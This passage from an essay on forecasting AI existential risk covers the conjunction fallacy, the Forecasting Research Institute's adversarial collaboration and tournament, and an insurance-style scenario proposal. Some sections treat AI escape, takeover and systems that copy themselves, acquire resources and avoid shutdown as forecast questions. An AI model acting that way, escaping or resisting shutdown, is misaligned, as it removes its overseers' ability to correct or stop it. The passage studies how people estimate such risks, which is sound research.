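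The distortion also depends on how people turn the story into a probability. People who judge the story as a whole tend to set the probability too high, while those who divide it into steps and give each a moderate probability can set it too low, as Soares suspected Carlsmith had done. Tversky and Kahneman thought that dividing a problem into parts gives some protection against the conjunction fallacy, though people still have to judge the parts by intuition.

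A simple change to the wording of a question can reduce the distortion more than you might expect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one.

| How they asked | Students who gave the second group a higher figure |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, and also asking what percentage were over 55 | 31% |
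| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, and also asking how many were over 55 | 11% |

Christiano's habit of imagining several futures and counting how many have some feature resembles the last two versions. A reader of any story about AI can ask how many of 100 futures include an AI that escapes, and then in how many of those it also takes control. The second number can't be larger than the first. Unlike the real men in the health survey, though, these futures are imagined by a reader whom the story has just influenced.

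This doesn't count against using a story to check whether several beliefs fit together, as Wentworth does. Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. One of their results also suggests that details can help people notice a contradiction. When they described a man called Bill who seemed likely to be bored by music, people did not rate "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" as more likely than either half. The contradiction was obvious when both halves were in the same sentence, but it would have been hidden if people had seen only a figure of 30%.

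## How much of the disagreement does style explain?

When Vaniver asked why the people in the 2021 debates sounded so different, Christiano attributed it to "moderate differences in functioning and large differences in communication style". He thought Yudkowsky had an unusual way of thinking about the future and was overselling it, but guessed that the larger difference was in how they talked, because they had different skills, tastes and standards for discussion.

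Christiano could be right about why he and Yudkowsky sound different, and the two could still disagree about takeoff for other reasons. Shah, after all, answered Yudkowsky's demand for concrete examples and remarked that this had turned out not to be the crux.

If style were the main cause of the disagreement, people who all answered in probabilities and had time to understand one another should end up fairly close together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a project that comes close to testing this.

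### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The researchers recruited two groups of eleven people who disagreed strongly.

The sceptics had taken part in an earlier FRI tournament, where each had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and explained the forecast well. Nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

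"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than "doom" because an AI that permanently ruled over billions of people wouldn't count.

The participants argued on a private forum from April to the end of May. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

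| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, and the arguments may not have caused even that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few weeks before the project began.

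### Four possible causes

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. One was that the groups hadn't engaged properly or didn't understand each other. To check, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics wrote that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for alarm is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants listed the same points when they described the sceptics' case. The sceptics described the concerned group's case about as well.

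One concerned participant also applied the sceptics' point about many steps to avoiding extinction, writing that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". A few people complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone can summarise an argument without fully grasping it. I think the result is still fairly strong evidence against the idea that these two groups were talking past each other.

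The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. The participants suggested about 250 cruxes, and FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. By the researchers' measure, learning the answer to one of the most useful questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

Different expectations about the longer term explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

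The groups were also closer when the question covered a thousand years and included disasters short of extinction, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable. On that question, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will be disastrous is about when the disaster will happen and how bad it will be.

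Definitions also matter. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary largely agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely and found the focus on it misleading. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about discussions of AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates premises about definitions from those about facts, causes and morals. Without this separation, a listener can mistake answers to different questions for a dispute about the facts.

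However, a gap remained for this century even with a broader definition. The medians were 1% and 32% for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

The last explanation was that the groups saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

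### What is left for style to explain

Everyone in the study answered in probabilities, so the form of the answers can't explain why the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics' at the end. But people can reach a probability in different ways, and FRI didn't control which method participants used. One participant might picture an AI takeover and ask how plausible each step is, while another looks up how often predictions of disaster have come true. One concerned participant summed up the sceptics' complaint by writing that a story about a catastrophe "is not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast".

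To separate the effect of method from the effect of belief, researchers would have to randomly assign people a method, as Hirt and Markman did with explanations of baseball results. FRI also chose people because they disagreed, so its study can't show how often misunderstanding causes disagreement among people who disagree less. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shah all take the danger seriously, and style could explain more of their disagreement than of the disagreement between FRI's two groups.

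FRI's earlier contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Participants answered the same question in the same form and still disagreed widely. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Answers varied far more within each group than between the two medians. The highest of the 88 superforecasters' estimates was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

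That ratio matters less than its size suggests, because few people would act differently on learning that a risk was one in a billion rather than one in a trillion. The spread among the 29 AI experts matters more. Apart from two outliers, their answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty, so people with similar expertise who filled in the same form disagreed about as much as any two people in the 2021 debates.

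The tournament also gives one reason to be wary of treating percentages as neutral. When FRI asked members of the public for the total risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in 30 million. The form of a question can therefore change the answer by a factor of more than a million, at least among people who have no settled view. This is less likely to have affected the sceptics in the collaboration, who had worked on the question for weeks.

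### Do people disagree about theory instead?

Nobody has seen an AI cause an extinction, so anyone who gives it a high probability must rely on theory to some extent. Two people can understand a theoretical argument equally well, find no mistake in it, and still differ over how much to trust it. Long arguments about unprecedented events have often turned out wrong, which is a reason for caution, but one reason to give them weight is that direct evidence may arrive too late to act on.

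There are some signs of this difference in the forecasts. FRI asked participants how their estimates would change if, by 2030, researchers had a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics would respond more to evidence from tests of real systems. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

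But the question about a solution also depended on trust in people, because experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether a solution counted. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people much like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah were four of the five.

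An invented example shows how much of the disagreement about AI risk can come from differences in trust in theory. In it, three people agree that the risk is 80% if the theoretical case for danger is sound and 0.1% if it isn't.

| Chance that the case is sound | Resulting estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| 90% | 72% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 5% | 4% |

A moderate difference in trust is enough to explain the gap between a pessimist and someone in the middle, but it explains the sceptics' median of 0.12% less easily. Someone with that estimate would have to give the case about a one-in-670 chance of being sound, even if they saw no other danger. Few people are that sure an argument is wrong just because it is theoretical. The sceptics had other reasons, including their beliefs that AI won't dominate the world for centuries and that some people would survive almost anything.

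Trust in theory may also help explain the difference in style. People who trust a theory that predicts how AI development ends have a reason to speak in definite scenarios, while those who distrust such theories will more naturally start from past frequencies and give a percentage. If so, the difference in style is partly a result of the disagreement. But people who take theory seriously don't always speak in definite scenarios. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps in a theoretical argument, and Christiano takes the theory seriously but answers from a probability distribution.

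### Bets

A bet requires someone who argues from a scenario and someone who argues from probabilities to commit to predictions about the same event. Yudkowsky and Christiano did this with their bet about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but observers learned little about takeoff from the result.

FRI's work suggests that this problem is common. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about the next few years while disagreeing about extinction. Even where their short-term forecasts differed, the outcome could have little bearing on the dispute about extinction. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so the experts were closer, but a person can expect AI to be brilliant at mathematics and still think it poses almost no risk of extinction.

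In the collaboration, several popular subjects for bets were nearly useless as cruxes. One was whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The median member of each group said the answer wouldn't change their estimate at all. Many members thought such growth would be unremarkable by past standards or would have no clear connection with the risk.

### Forecasts that assume an event

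Another method is to ask both sides what they would believe if a particular event happened. This can show whether they disagree about how likely the event is or about what it would mean. The figures below are group medians. The starting estimates were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
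|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

When both groups assumed that evaluators would find dangerous abilities, their estimates of the risk were still 24 points apart. Most of the dispute would therefore remain if evaluators did find such abilities.

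Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the same question with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, who began 22.7 points apart. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19. The question was one of the best the project found for reducing disagreement, but it would reduce this pair's disagreement only if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

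Arithmetic limits how far either side can expect any such question to move their estimate. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will soon be 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. So she has to expect that her estimate will probably stay where it is. Her opponent can't consistently expect a large change in his own estimate either, because he would already have made part of it.

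People may also imagine different things when they assume the same event. A sceptic told that an AI "avoided shutdown" may think of a program that barely met the criteria in a test, while a pessimist may think of one that defied a government. Some concerned participants thought the finding would be reassuring because it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time. A short story about the event could remove this ambiguity, so the method works better with some of the concreteness that Yudkowsky wanted.

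The figures are rough. FRI asked almost the same question about evaluators twice, once for a ten-minute answer and once for an answer that took about an hour. The concerned group's median probability for the event was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the slow one. FRI also asked about one event at a time, so the results don't show what participants would think if several happened together.

### Several scenarios with weights

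Researchers can describe several complete scenarios, rather than a single event, and ask everyone how likely each one is. Someone who argues from one expected scenario then has to say how likely it is, and someone who argues from a distribution has to assign probabilities to specific futures.

FRI has tried a version of this with a standing panel of experts, described in *Introducing LEAP*. The experts estimated that 23% of the panel would say, by 2030, that the scenario describing "rapid" AI progress by then was the closest match to reality. FRI first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after critics pointed out the mistake.

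Two experts can give the same number and mean different things by it. One may think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone on the panel calls it rapid. Another may be sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%. Researchers ask about the panel's future judgement because a detailed scenario never comes true exactly, so somebody has to decide which one came closest. This makes the question answerable, but the answers aren't quite what readers want to know.

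Panellists who weight scenarios may also give them weights that total more than 100%, as Tetlock's experts on Canada did, so they should at least see all the scenarios together and make the weights total 100%.

### Writing the world in which the other side is right

The summaries in the collaboration tested whether people could repeat their opponents' arguments. A harder exercise would be for each side to describe in detail a world in which its opponents turn out to be right. A sceptic would write the most believable history she can in which AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and a pessimist would write one in which powerful AI arrives and people are still in charge in 2100. Both would then estimate the chance of each step in both histories.

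Soares asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a hopeful story, and a similar request could be useful for the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) study. Their forecasts leave centuries between AI surpassing humans at nearly all valuable mental work and AI becoming the main force in the world. Some sceptics pointed to physical abilities that AI would still lack, and to a long tail of tasks that would still need people, but FRI says it still can't fully explain the gap. More percentages probably won't explain it, but a sceptic's account of a single decade in the 2200s might, if it detailed who makes decisions and why the AI systems don't.

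People doing the exercise can write a good story and still give it a tiny probability. Writing the story may also make it seem more likely for bad reasons, as the experiments on imagined outcomes suggest. So the exercise is more useful for finding where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

### Stories for underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a permanent arrangement that uses both styles. Their starting point is that analysts can't give a probability to a disaster nobody has thought of. People also tend to assume that nothing can happen that is worse than what has happened already. The proposal divides the work between two groups:

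1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe involving AI.
2. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They also keep track of real events.
3. The agency combines their estimates into an updated figure for that type of risk and publishes it with the story.
4. The agency writes another story, and the process repeats.

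They took the idea from an American government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction. In their own AI example, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent, makes five vials in a laboratory, and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride in.

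In the simplest form of their model, disasters of a given type happen at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. To use invented numbers, if a disaster happened once every fifty years on average and cost an average of $100 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year. Each new story can change either estimate if it describes a kind of disaster the underwriters had left out.

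The proposal addresses a weakness in each style. The writers can tell a story without pretending that it is likely, and the underwriters get something more specific to judge than "AI catastrophe". Carpenter and colleagues also want to keep the two groups independent, so that nobody estimates the probability of their own story. They hope this will restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because an implausible story will get a low probability.

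They offer a design and a mathematical model, and the hardest step is estimating the probability. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly had to estimate losses, which they could work out from the buildings and workers they cover. They have no comparable records for how often an AI will help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Keeping the writers separate also doesn't stop a vivid text from swaying the underwriters. A single detailed story is so unlikely that its probability is little help in estimating the total risk, unless the underwriters can estimate how many similar stories remain unwritten.

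Extinction fits the scheme worst, since no insurer would survive to pay claims. A sceptical and a pessimistic underwriter would also still disagree about an AI that takes power. But they would be reading the same text, so they could go through it together and find the first step where their numbers differ.
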